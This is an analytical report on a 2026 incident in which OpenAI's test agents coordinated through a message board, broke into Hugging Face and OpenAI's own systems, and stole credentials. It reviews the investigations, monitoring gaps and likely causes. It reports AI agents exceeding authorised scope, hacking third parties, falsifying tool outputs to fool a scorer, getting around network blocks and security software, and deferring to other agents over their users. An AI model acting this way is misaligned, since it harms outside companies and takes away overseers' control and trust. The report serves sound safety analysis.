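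The agents ran commands on 41 of the workers, the parts of Hugging Face's live system that process datasets. Less than 13 hours after taking control of one worker, they had administrator-level access in several clusters of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories, a limited amount of internal data, and credentials for the company's private network and messaging system. One agent made a change in a private code repository and proposed merging it, but nobody did.

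None of this seems to have helped the agents with their exercises. PHASEONE[big] sent agents to find out whether Hugging Face's machines also supplied the ExploitGym targets, because they could then have replaced the targets with their own easier versions. They found no connection. METR does not know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. If so, the attack lost its organisers by chance, more than a day before Hugging Face shut out the last agents.

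### How the agents justified joining

In Irregular's tests, agents often mistook a real company for part of the exercise. But METR found no OpenAI agent that considered the attack on Hugging Face an intended part of its task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems exceeded the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

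That agent's first reason is a poor one. If the permitted route fails, the agent has learnt something about the flaw that OpenAI would want to know, and it can report that. Mythos 5 made a similar choice in AISI's test. Its instructions ruled out the intended solution, so it went into a forbidden part of the range.

The second reason is that many of OpenAI's agents treated the board as a team, and a few treated it as an authority. This is new, because no other case so far involved so many agents working together. One agent found credentials for a cloud computing service and noted that nothing on the board prohibited using them outside Hugging Face. It was looking for permission from the other agents, who had no power to give it. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, which may explain why they accepted assignments from strangers so readily. Experiments are needed to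 find out whether a model will do things in a group that it would not do alone, since these transcripts don't show what each agent would have done without the board.

Some agents objected to parts of the attack. One refused to join, calling what it saw malicious. Another would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using the company's stolen credentials. A third found an email login on the Modal customer's machine and asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the agent that had asked complied. METR's record identifies the agent that vetoed it as 38148C, apparently the one that had posted the stolen Hugging Face credentials and devised the malicious dataset.

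So at least some of these agents could recognise a limit and keep to it when another agent stated it plainly. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what an agent did.

No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one, although by then agents on the board had internet access and at least one email login.

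It is unclear how many of the 700 agents knew they were exceeding their authority. METR checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, and reports that agents "often" wrote that they were doing so. Its estimate of how many agents joined is much firmer.

### Answers or the scorer

OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and describes the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

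METR had a model analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
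| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified about 60 of the agents as motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 as motivated mainly by solutions or records of other runs.

METR's explanation fits better with what the agents already knew. They could calculate their flags, and many were confident that their exercises had no solution, so there was no answer to steal. They still needed a way to make a flag look legitimate, which required knowing what the scorer examined.

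But the evidence does not separate the two motives well. A record of another run might contain a solution and also show how the scorer had treated it. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems hoped to find earlier agents' logs for its exact task, and reasoned that even logs of failed attempts might contain something new. The agents also took private CyberGym files, which would have been useful for either purpose. METR's researchers did not have time to check the model's classifications closely, and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

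The reports may partly describe different days. On 8 July, agents were asking the board for public material about the exercises, which fits OpenAI's account. By 11 July they had spent more than two days on the scorer, and METR's account fits the large group of agents that joined then. Many of them probably had no definite plan and joined because the attack looked promising.

Both motives are forms of reward hacking, but they lead agents to different targets. Agents looking for answers will go where answers might be stored, which a handler can often guess. If they are trying to understand the scorer, they may attack anything that could hold traces of it, including the handler's own systems. OpenAI's agents did attack the company's package server, before and after they broke into Hugging Face.

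### What OpenAI found about the causes

OpenAI's clearest evidence concerns the unsolvable exercises, the 198 of 898 that no model had ever answered correctly in any of its internal tests. They made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Some of the 198 exercises that agents never solved may just be very hard. But if 30 to 40% of all the exercises are impossible, there should be at least 269 impossible ones, which is more than the number never solved. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's scorer did not check which flaw an agent had used, so agents may have "solved" some impossible exercises through other flaws.

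The share of agents on the board also rose with the amount of reasoning that OpenAI allowed them. An agent that works for longer has more chances to come across the board, and one that solves its exercise quickly has no reason to go looking, so the rise doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model less scrupulous. But tests that allow a very large amount of reasoning, which laboratories run to find the limits of a model's ability, also give the model the most opportunity to stray.

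OpenAI then searched its training records for the origins of this behaviour. It trains models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent found a weakness that let it read the original, copied the code into its answer, and received a high score.

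In another case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took full control of the machine and changed the time directly. The scorer rewarded this too, so the model learnt that a task that seemed impossible might be solvable by going outside the permitted tools.

OpenAI reports that this sort of probing became more common during part of one training run that contributed to the research model. In one such run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about level, but serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit began in exercises that rewarded agents for working together through an official tool, then spread to settings without one.

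This explanation is plausible, and OpenAI had little reason to invent it, since it puts much of the blame on the company's own training. But the evidence consists of examples and trends. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained the same way but without rewards for the shortcuts, so it is unclear how much of the July behaviour those rewards caused.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the research model primarily drove the incident, which agrees with METR's figures. But an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol also ran commands on a Hugging Face worker, and others read rows from private datasets. Sol's share of about 5% does not show that it was less inclined to attack, because neither report says how many of the agents OpenAI launched were running it.

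OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents in. None of the three was rare at OpenAI by July. The impossible tasks were part of the benchmark, OpenAI had deliberately trained its models to be persistent, and agents had been leaving one another messages since May. AISI's agents also improvised a message system later the same month. One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot", which seems to fit the evidence better.

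### What METR could and could not check

OpenAI chose the period that METR investigated. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but METR saw only one transcript from before 7 July. METR's remit excluded the earlier message boards and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so no one outside OpenAI has confirmed its evidence on causes.

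METR eventually had nearly complete records for the chosen week. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which contained roughly 30% of the messages about the attack, and raised the total to about 1,300 after METR asked for more. METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to the exact action that produced them, and identified the likely author of six more. This is good support for the counts of agents and messages.

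The account of the agents' reasoning is less certain. OpenAI had cut off access to the research model after the incident, so METR could not question it or replay its transcripts with different facts, as Anthropic did with its own models. METR had to rely on what the agents wrote at the time, the kind of evidence that had misled Anthropic about Mythos 5 in July. The risk of being misled may be smaller here, because many of the agents' statements count against them rather than excuse them, as when an agent writes that it is out of scope and then carries on.

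OpenAI also limited what METR could publish. OpenAI could remove confidential material, and it allowed only 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased the rest. METR says that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 of free computing for the analysis. METR admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its judgment calls in drafting the report.

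The investigation's greatest weakness is that people read only a small part of the material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the three investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reading agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described an attacker's disguised change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. METR noticed no deliberate lies, but it thinks it could have missed some, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had carried out the attack.

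## What OpenAI could see of its agents, and when

OpenAI recorded its agents' commands and reasoning while they attacked Hugging Face. But its automated monitoring of reasoning focused on internal coding work and largely left out research tests, so staff depended on alerts about networks and accounts. OpenAI gives the dates of the main alerts in its technical report.

| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
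|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Nothing that OpenAI reports |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network | Traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert after the package server failed, then signs that agents had taken it over | Rebuilt the server and resumed tests on 7 July |
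| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure of a break-in | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity linked to the package server | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Contacted Hugging Face again and made the connection |

### Warnings before the attack

On 26 May agents reached the internet through the package server for the first time. Around then, an internal team noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom the team told.

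If the team had seen only a few notes, it could reasonably have treated them as a curiosity. The first asked for a missing file. OpenAI also allowed some training runs limited internet access, so a stray connection could have looked like the result of a wrong setting. But on the same day, agents in another research project used Hugging Face users' login tokens to set up a relay on the company's platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. It is unclear whether the team knew that agents were using strangers' accounts. If it did, it would have had much less excuse for treating the notes as harmless.

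Staff also had outside evidence that agents could break out of their test environments. In May, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping a sandbox. OpenAI was one of four developers to supply models and internal information for the report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

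The alert of 27 June was more serious. A scan during a hacking test is not alarming in itself, since attackers scan a network to find out what they can reach, but the responders also found that the agents were using the package server to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, so both findings showed that its controls had failed. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to stop.

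OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. They may have thought the activity was contained, since they apparently knew of no effects outside the company. They also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator access to the server the evening before and created their own accounts. The agents kept that access for another week, until they overloaded the server and it failed.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. That conclusion is fair for 27 June, when staff correctly identified what the agents were doing and let them continue.

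On 5 July staff found the takeover, took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. The next day they reported the flaw to the server's maker. This was a sound response to the software vulnerability, but it left the agents with the same unsolvable exercises and the same reasons to look for another way out. METR's earliest transcripts from the restarted tests begin at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by 00:06, about three hours later.

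In its August summary, OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or what it meant that agents were communicating. Yet on-call responders had found the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen one in May. If the leaders had known, they would have had good reason to ask whether the restarted agents would find one another again. It is unclear whether they would have delayed the tests.

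Some people at OpenAI may have seen more than the company has described. Reuters, in text carried by CTech, cites three people who said an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, with instructions for escaping OpenAI's internal constraints. One person also said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. The notes sound like the message board, but Reuters could not establish a link to the July attack. According to a passage quoted by skybrian, an OpenAI spokeswoman said the article contained "several inaccuracies" and did not reply when asked what they were.

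### Eleven days without an alert

OpenAI reports no alert of its own between 8 July, when the agents returned to the internet, and 19 July. In that time the agents broke into the Modal customer's application and then Hugging Face. On 13 July they also took administrator control of the rebuilt package server, eight days after staff discovered the first takeover.

A package server is supposed to fetch files from outside, so its outgoing traffic may not have looked suspicious. But there was another sign on 9 July, when OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that was trying to reach the internet. The agent later found a way around the controls. OpenAI does not say whether the block set off an alert.

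OpenAI could also have looked at the server's file listing. The part it copied on 20 July listed about 20 million files and folders. METR estimates from a first inspection that, excluding the message board's 1.2 million entries, less than 5% of the listing came from ordinary use of the server. Over 90% seemed to come from agents trying to cheat on hacking exercises. The copy includes six days of activity after the attack, so it doesn't show exactly what a person would have seen on 10 July, but anyone who had opened the listing that week would probably have realised that something was wrong.

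Four people told Reuters that OpenAI often runs many tests at once, which can make it hard for employees to watch them all, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Nobody could have followed each of the tens of thousands of agents in this test alone, but staff did not need to, because the agents had gathered on one server that OpenAI controlled.

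### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face caught the attack with the help of a language model. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a model to separate real threats from daily noise in its security signals. The system flagged the attack by connecting several signals, none of which revealed it alone.

Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the security training organisation SANS Institute, co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed. In a post for SANS, he explains that each of the agents' early probes was too minor for anyone to escalate. A company that looked at each probe separately could have missed the attack for longer.

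Even so, the agents were inside for more than two days. Hugging Face doesn't say when its system first flagged them. The attack ran from Saturday to Monday, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". This suggests the weekend slowed its response. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends.

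By the time Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it had correctly worked out that the attacker was an autonomous system of agents. The company had a record of more than 17,000 events, spread across many short-lived sandboxes, and thought the software looked like a harness for security research. The Cloud Security Alliance, which published the post-mortem, lists signs of an AI attacker, including many parallel actions, repeated actions, and invented material in the logs.

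Hugging Face could not tell which model was responsible or who was running it. It thought the model might be a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or a freely downloadable one without safeguards. Both imply a hostile operator, and the company reported the attack to law enforcement. It was sensible to assume hostility after losing production credentials, and nothing in the company's disclosure suggests that it had reason to suspect a laboratory test.

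The agents made the investigation harder by leaving long passages of their own commentary and pieces of benchmark code in the records. Lee writes that responders could not tell some of this code from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence), so the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Hugging Face's disclosure describes separating real damage from "decoy activity", as if the attacker had planted false trails. Lee thinks the agents produced the false evidence unintentionally. His reading fits better with OpenAI's later finding that the agents were concerned with their exercises and the scorer.

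By late July the company had a much fuller account. Its technical timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which it recovered from the agents' logs on a code sandbox, according to skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Much of what the company knew about the attackers therefore came from records they had left behind, and the attack would have been harder to reconstruct if they had deleted them.

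That account may still have been incomplete. According to Lee's post, Hugging Face said that the agents took no user data. In August, OpenAI wrote that an agent had downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account on 12 July. Hugging Face may have defined user data more narrowly, or it may not yet have found the download.

### How the companies made the connection

On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By then, both companies had evidence that could have identified the attacker. OpenAI had been running hacking agents in sandboxes and had caught them taking over a server less than two weeks earlier. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of OpenAI's package server and the outside storage account that the agents had used, though it is unclear when anyone there recognised either.

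Hugging Face's public description could have fit many attackers, so OpenAI's staff had no particular reason to suspect their own agents unless they knew about the earlier escapes, in which case they should have checked. The agents were still attacking OpenAI's internal systems, and comparing evidence on 17 July might have stopped them before they took over a research cluster two days later.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents gained administrator control of the cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them to interfere with the tool. AISI had shut down its own test within an hour of an alert, but it had far fewer agents to check.

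OpenAI saw no connection to Hugging Face until 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company to have them revoked. Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the affair. OpenAI thus connected its agents to the attack partly by luck, because they had left the stolen credentials where its investigators happened to search.

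Fortune puts the delay at a week, which is right counting from the end of the attack, but it was nine days from when the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems. Fox Business reports a claim by four people, including Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, that the two companies did not communicate until 20 July. They may not have counted a customer's enquiry on 17 July.

OpenAI's first public account made its monitoring look better than the later evidence supports. After describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This suggested that OpenAI had caught that attack, but the August report shows that the alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

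Even after making the connection, OpenAI took time to find every copy of the research model. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, then found another version running on 29 July.

### Why the records were hard to use

The transcripts that METR received in August did not give the time of each action. METR estimated the times, and OpenAI looked up 20 exact ones so that METR could check its method. Without times, an investigator cannot easily tell whether an agent learned of a stolen password before or after another agent posted it.

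Most of the 1.2 million message board entries were fragments of files. METR identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them, but opened or ran far fewer. The ordinary messages were in a dense shorthand of task numbers, nicknames and abbreviations, which the agents usually understood at once and people did not. METR's investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in some joint project, and learned on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name.

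The records also had gaps. When an agent's container restarted, the latest part of its transcript could disappear, and some transcripts ended early for unknown reasons. METR thinks it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The agents had also gained administrator access to the server before OpenAI copied the board, so they could have deleted messages. METR found failed attempts to delete messages but no successful ones, and thinks the agents are unlikely to have changed much.

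Agents also altered some of their recorded tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test. The agents wrote openly in their reasoning that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and METR found no case where they said they wanted to fool people.

The true share is probably somewhat higher than 7%, because METR's search missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the main board. METR also can't rule out having missed subtler changes. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs shown to its scorers and monitors. This seems to conflict with METR's finding that the transcripts OpenAI gave it contained false outputs. The two may be describing different logs, or OpenAI may mean that its system accurately stored outputs that were already false. Either way, a handler who checks an agent's report against the tool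 outputs can't assume those outputs are accurate.

### AI models as investigators

Hugging Face and METR both needed AI to read their evidence and ran into safeguards meant to stop hackers. Hugging Face first sent its attack records to commercial models, but their filters blocked the requests for being full of attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would normally take days. The filters on GPT-5.6 Sol caused METR similar trouble until OpenAI turned them off.

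METR's AI analysts often managed teams of other agents, and together they wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could, but the analysts' reports were long and hard to follow, and tended to obscure the important findings. METR thinks a competent person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' mistakes.

Small differences in the search criteria also changed the results a great deal. METR's final search found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches had put the figure at around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also covered some other tampering with the scorer. Both figures could be reasonable for the criteria used.

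The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the attacking models. After one analyst played down the disguised change to Hugging Face's code, METR asked a second to review the case. The second analyst replied that the first might have made the conduct sound too serious, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. It made the same mistake as many of the attackers, treating the permission they gave one another as if it carried some authority.

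METR worries that reading thousands of messages between cooperating agents might make an analyst model more likely to side with them. One from another developer would have reduced this risk, although OpenAI might have been reluctant to send its transcripts to a competitor. Hugging Face avoided the problem by accident when it chose GLM-5.2, since it did not yet know whose model had attacked it. Its disclosure gives no error rate, so we can't tell whether its analysis was more accurate.

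### Whether today's monitoring would have caught the attack

OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of reasoning to research training and tests. In its technical report, OpenAI claims that its current system would have detected the agents' early misconduct in July and paged security staff more than 24 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The first Hugging Face server disclosed its files at 04:38 on 11 July, so the page would have had to go out before 04:38 on 10 July. By then, agents had been on the internet for 52 hours and had broken into the Modal customer's application. They were also frank about what they were doing, so a monitor that reads reasoning would have had plenty to find. One agent, for example, described the package server as "a covert mailbox among agents".

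A monitor would also have needed to catch only one agent. In the first three hours of the main board, 53 agents posted messages. A monitor with only a 5% chance of flagging each of them would have had about a 93% chance (1 − 0.95^53) of flagging at least one, if those chances were independent. The real figure could be lower, because most of the agents were copies of the same model and a monitor that missed one might miss them all.

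OpenAI's claim is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle the next incident. After studying the attack, the company improved the monitor's ability to find this kind of behaviour in old records, and it acknowledges the benefit of hindsight. It does not say how much of that improvement went into the system that now pages staff. A monitor adjusted to recognise July's misconduct will do well on July's transcripts. A fairer test would use a version from before the attack, or a kind of misconduct the monitor's designers had never seen. OpenAI has not published results from either test, or the number of transcripts behind its claim.

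It also gives no rate of false alarms, which matters in a test where agents constantly write about breaking into systems. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents, staff would have to sort through 200 false alarms. OpenAI adds that its customer-facing filters would have flagged the ExploitGym outputs as unsafe. But those filters detect dangerous hacking, which the exercises required, so they would presumably have flagged agents that behaved properly too.

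A preliminary experiment with OpenAI's "auto-review" is more relevant. In auto-review, a second model checks commands that need extra permissions before they run. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tried, but OpenAI doesn't say how many harmless actions it would also have flagged.

This kind of monitoring also depends on agents describing their conduct accurately. When Anthropic tried a monitor on the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, the monitor missed nearly everything because the agent talked about a simulation. OpenAI's agents were easier to monitor because they wrote that they were out of scope.

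Still, OpenAI's staff had seen message boards and forbidden internet access in late May, so they did not need hindsight to look for them. OpenAI could have built a monitor in June to search for both, and both reappeared on 8 July. So OpenAI is probably right that monitoring could have raised an alarm a day before the attack, and a simpler monitor than its present one might have been enough.

Staff paged on 9 July might not have stopped the test. Those who received the alert on 27 June had two weeks to prevent the attack and understood roughly what the agents were doing, but they let them carry on. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June alarm was real, so this rule would have required a pause even with the monitoring OpenAI already had.

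## Why the agents strayed

Handlers need to know why their agents strayed before they can safely restart a paused test. OpenAI restarted its tests in July with the same unsolvable exercises, and its agents soon found another way out. The five main possible causes are incomplete instructions, a belief that the target was simulated, persistence on an impossible task, habits that training had rewarded, and the influence of other agents.

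| Case | Did the handler state the scope? | Could the agent complete the task? | Did it know the target was real? | Were safeguards off? | Did other agents influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Unknown | Sometimes | Probably | No, but the operators misled the model | Unknown |
| Switch from Langflow to n8n | Unknown | Not with the attacks it tried | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
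| Opus 4.7, real chat application | No | Unknown | Yes, eventually | Yes | None reported |
| Mythos 5, Python package | No | Unknown | Disputed | Yes | None reported |
| Anthropic's research model | No | Not after its target shut down | Only late, and then it stopped | Yes | None reported |
| Opus 4.6, January | Unknown | Not after it cut off its own target | It had brief doubts | Unknown | None reported |
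| OpenAI model at Irregular | Partly | Unknown | No, according to OpenAI | Partly | None reported |
| Meta model at Irregular | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Medicare portal | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mythos 5 at AISI | Targets yes, internet use no | Yes, with the right prompt | Mixed evidence | Yes | In some runs |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes | Often not | Apparently | Yes | Yes |

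The ransomware case would add another row of unknowns, because Sysdig never saw the operator's instructions.

Most of the laboratory tests had safeguards off, so comparing them can't show how much turning them off mattered. Every row also describes an agent that strayed or may have strayed, but most agents at AISI worked under the same permissive conditions without straying onto the internet. Experiments separate the causes better because they can change one condition and hold the rest fixed.

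### Gaps in the instructions

Agents may stray because nobody told them where to stop. When a note from the operator prohibited access, Opus 4.7 did not carry out the attack in any replay. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope.

AISI's prompt had a narrower gap. According to OpenAI, it listed the simulated networks to attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain what the agents could do with their internet access. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions involved that access. In one, it used the GitHub token that another agent had left behind, tried to get around request limits, and registered accounts with outside network services. In the other, it made a server holding attack code for the range reachable from the public internet, though the set-up did not work. Sol was still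 trying to break into the range, which was the right target, but by means the prompt did not cover. A careful human tester would have asked before using a stranger's token, but a list of targets alone could leave this open.

The attack on Hugging Face does not fit this explanation, because OpenAI had told its agents to use only the specified flaw, and some of them wrote that they were going beyond what the user had authorised.

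Overly forceful instructions can also lead an agent to stray. In March 2026, months before its faulty tests came to light, Irregular published *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, a study of agents doing office work in a simulated company. The agents' instructions did not mention hacking. In one scenario, a user asked for the name of the next chief executive, which was in a restricted report. An analyst agent reported that it had no access. The lead agent, whose instructions included "Do not take no for an answer!", replied that the board was furious and ordered the analyst to exploit any weakness it could find. The analyst found one and used it to pass as an administrator.

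In another scenario, a user asked an agent to download a file that was in fact malware, and security software blocked the download. The agent was likely to give up at that point, but in one run it found an administrator's password in an unrelated file and switched the software off. In the last scenario, two agents were writing social media posts when a malicious user, claiming management's approval, told them to include a password. They usually refused, but in some runs one agent persuaded the other that the decision was "above our pay grade", and they disguised the password to get it past the company's leak filter.

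Irregular blames four things: freedom to run any command, prompts that call a task urgent or ask for creativity, obstacles such as "access denied" messages, and encouragement from other agents. But it does not report removing any of these to see what changed, and it gives no run counts, rates or model names. The study shows that agents can stray, but not how often or which of the four factors was responsible. In two of the scenarios, the user wanted the harm, so the agents came up with only the way around the defences.

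The findings apply only partly to hacking tasks. An office agent that finds a document locked should normally stop and report it, but a hacking agent is told to get past access controls and has to notice when they protect a system that belongs to someone other than its target. The study applies more closely to the Medicare case, in which an agent doing health research broke into a government portal.

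### Taking a real target for a simulated one

An agent that attacks a company because it thinks the company is fictional should stop when it learns the company is real. OpenAI's description of the website break-in at Irregular is consistent with this, but outsiders can't check it without the agent's reasoning. The case of Anthropic's research model, which stopped after recognising a real company, is better documented, but it only partly matches the prediction because the model seldom stopped promptly in replays.

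This explanation fits Opus 4.7 least well. The model correctly identified the business as real but carried on, and adding proof of the company's age to the transcript made almost no difference.

Agents can also believe that one part of their surroundings is real and another is not. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent at AISI as judging it more likely than not that "GitHub is genuinely real". The agent still seems to have concluded that the developers on GitHub belonged to the exercise. A person could make the same mistake, since a test designer might well plant invented developers on a real site. Convincing an agent that it is on the real internet may therefore not be enough to protect the people there.

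Mythos 5's reasons for believing in a simulation were also weak. In the Python package run, it did not recognise the organisations vouching for its secure connections and took this as a sign that they were fake, but they were genuine. In AISI's follow-up experiments, it continued the attack in every run even after researchers had clarified the situation, which would be odd if the false belief had been the cause. More likely, the agent was looking for a reason to continue and used the belief as one. An agent like that may find another justification when someone corrects the first.

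### Stuck on a task that could not be done

If impossible tasks cause straying, stuck agents should do most of it, and agents should stray less when they have an acceptable way to give up. The Hugging Face attack fits the first prediction well, since exercises that no model had solved dominated the message board. The best evidence for the second is that Anthropic's research model quickly gave up in every replay once it had permission to end a broken task.

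An impossible task alone rarely makes an agent stray, though. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told an agent that couldn't finish to write "ABORT" and explain why. Of 60 agents working alone, four cheated. In this setting, then, most agents with an impossible task and a permitted way to quit obeyed the rule. METR's account of OpenAI's instructions mentions no permitted way to quit. It is also harder for an agent to know when to give up on a hacking exercise, because it can see that a programming test is wrong but can seldom prove that a system can't be broken into.

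Determination to finish the task can't fully explain the January incident, because Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine between attempts to end its own run. A model with hacking tools and nothing left to do may keep hacking when the harness prompts it for another action.

### Habits that training rewarded

OpenAI found training exercises in which agents had earned high scores by going outside the permitted tools. If this explains why the agents strayed in July, agents should tend to put what the scorer accepts ahead of what the handler wants, and this tendency should grow with more training.

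*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested both predictions on o3, an older OpenAI model. The researchers came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory. A model that aims to please its grader behaves just like one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards that. To tell the two apart, the researchers gave o3 false beliefs about the grader.

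Researchers took an early and a late snapshot from an o3 training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy of each snapshot on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences were swapped. They then gave each copy coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

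| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before reading any of the documents, the late snapshot broke its promise at close to the higher rate, which suggests it already acted as though the grader rewarded finishing. Across 14 other coding tests, later snapshots also sided more often with the grader on programming style. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leaders, with no grader involved, the pattern changed comparatively little. So training seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders in particular.

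Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that rewarding shortcuts in one place can change a model's behaviour elsewhere.

The experiment is good evidence that such a habit can develop, but not of how often it leads to an attack. Breaking a promise in a coding task is much milder than breaking into a company, and the models of July 2026 were newer and had different training. Telling a reward-seeking agent that the grader punishes shortcuts may deter it only if it thinks the grader will notice them. OpenAI's agents believed that the scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to deceive it.

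More training does not always make agents more likely to stray. In AISI's simulated challenges, the newer Mythos 5.1 attacked far less often than Mythos 5, though it may have recognised the test. Training alone also can't explain why one copy of a model strays and another does not. All 43 Mythos 5 agents that AISI ran had the same training, but 34 of them took no unsanctioned action on the internet.

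### What other agents were doing

Most agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face after one of them posted a working method. This is consistent with agents copying each other, but the method might also have attracted each of them separately.

Vaid's experiments can separate these effects. They involved 20,111 agents, most running the model gpt-5.6-luna. In the team experiments, each agent could read a file of its teammates' earlier programs, each labelled as accepted or rejected by the tests. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

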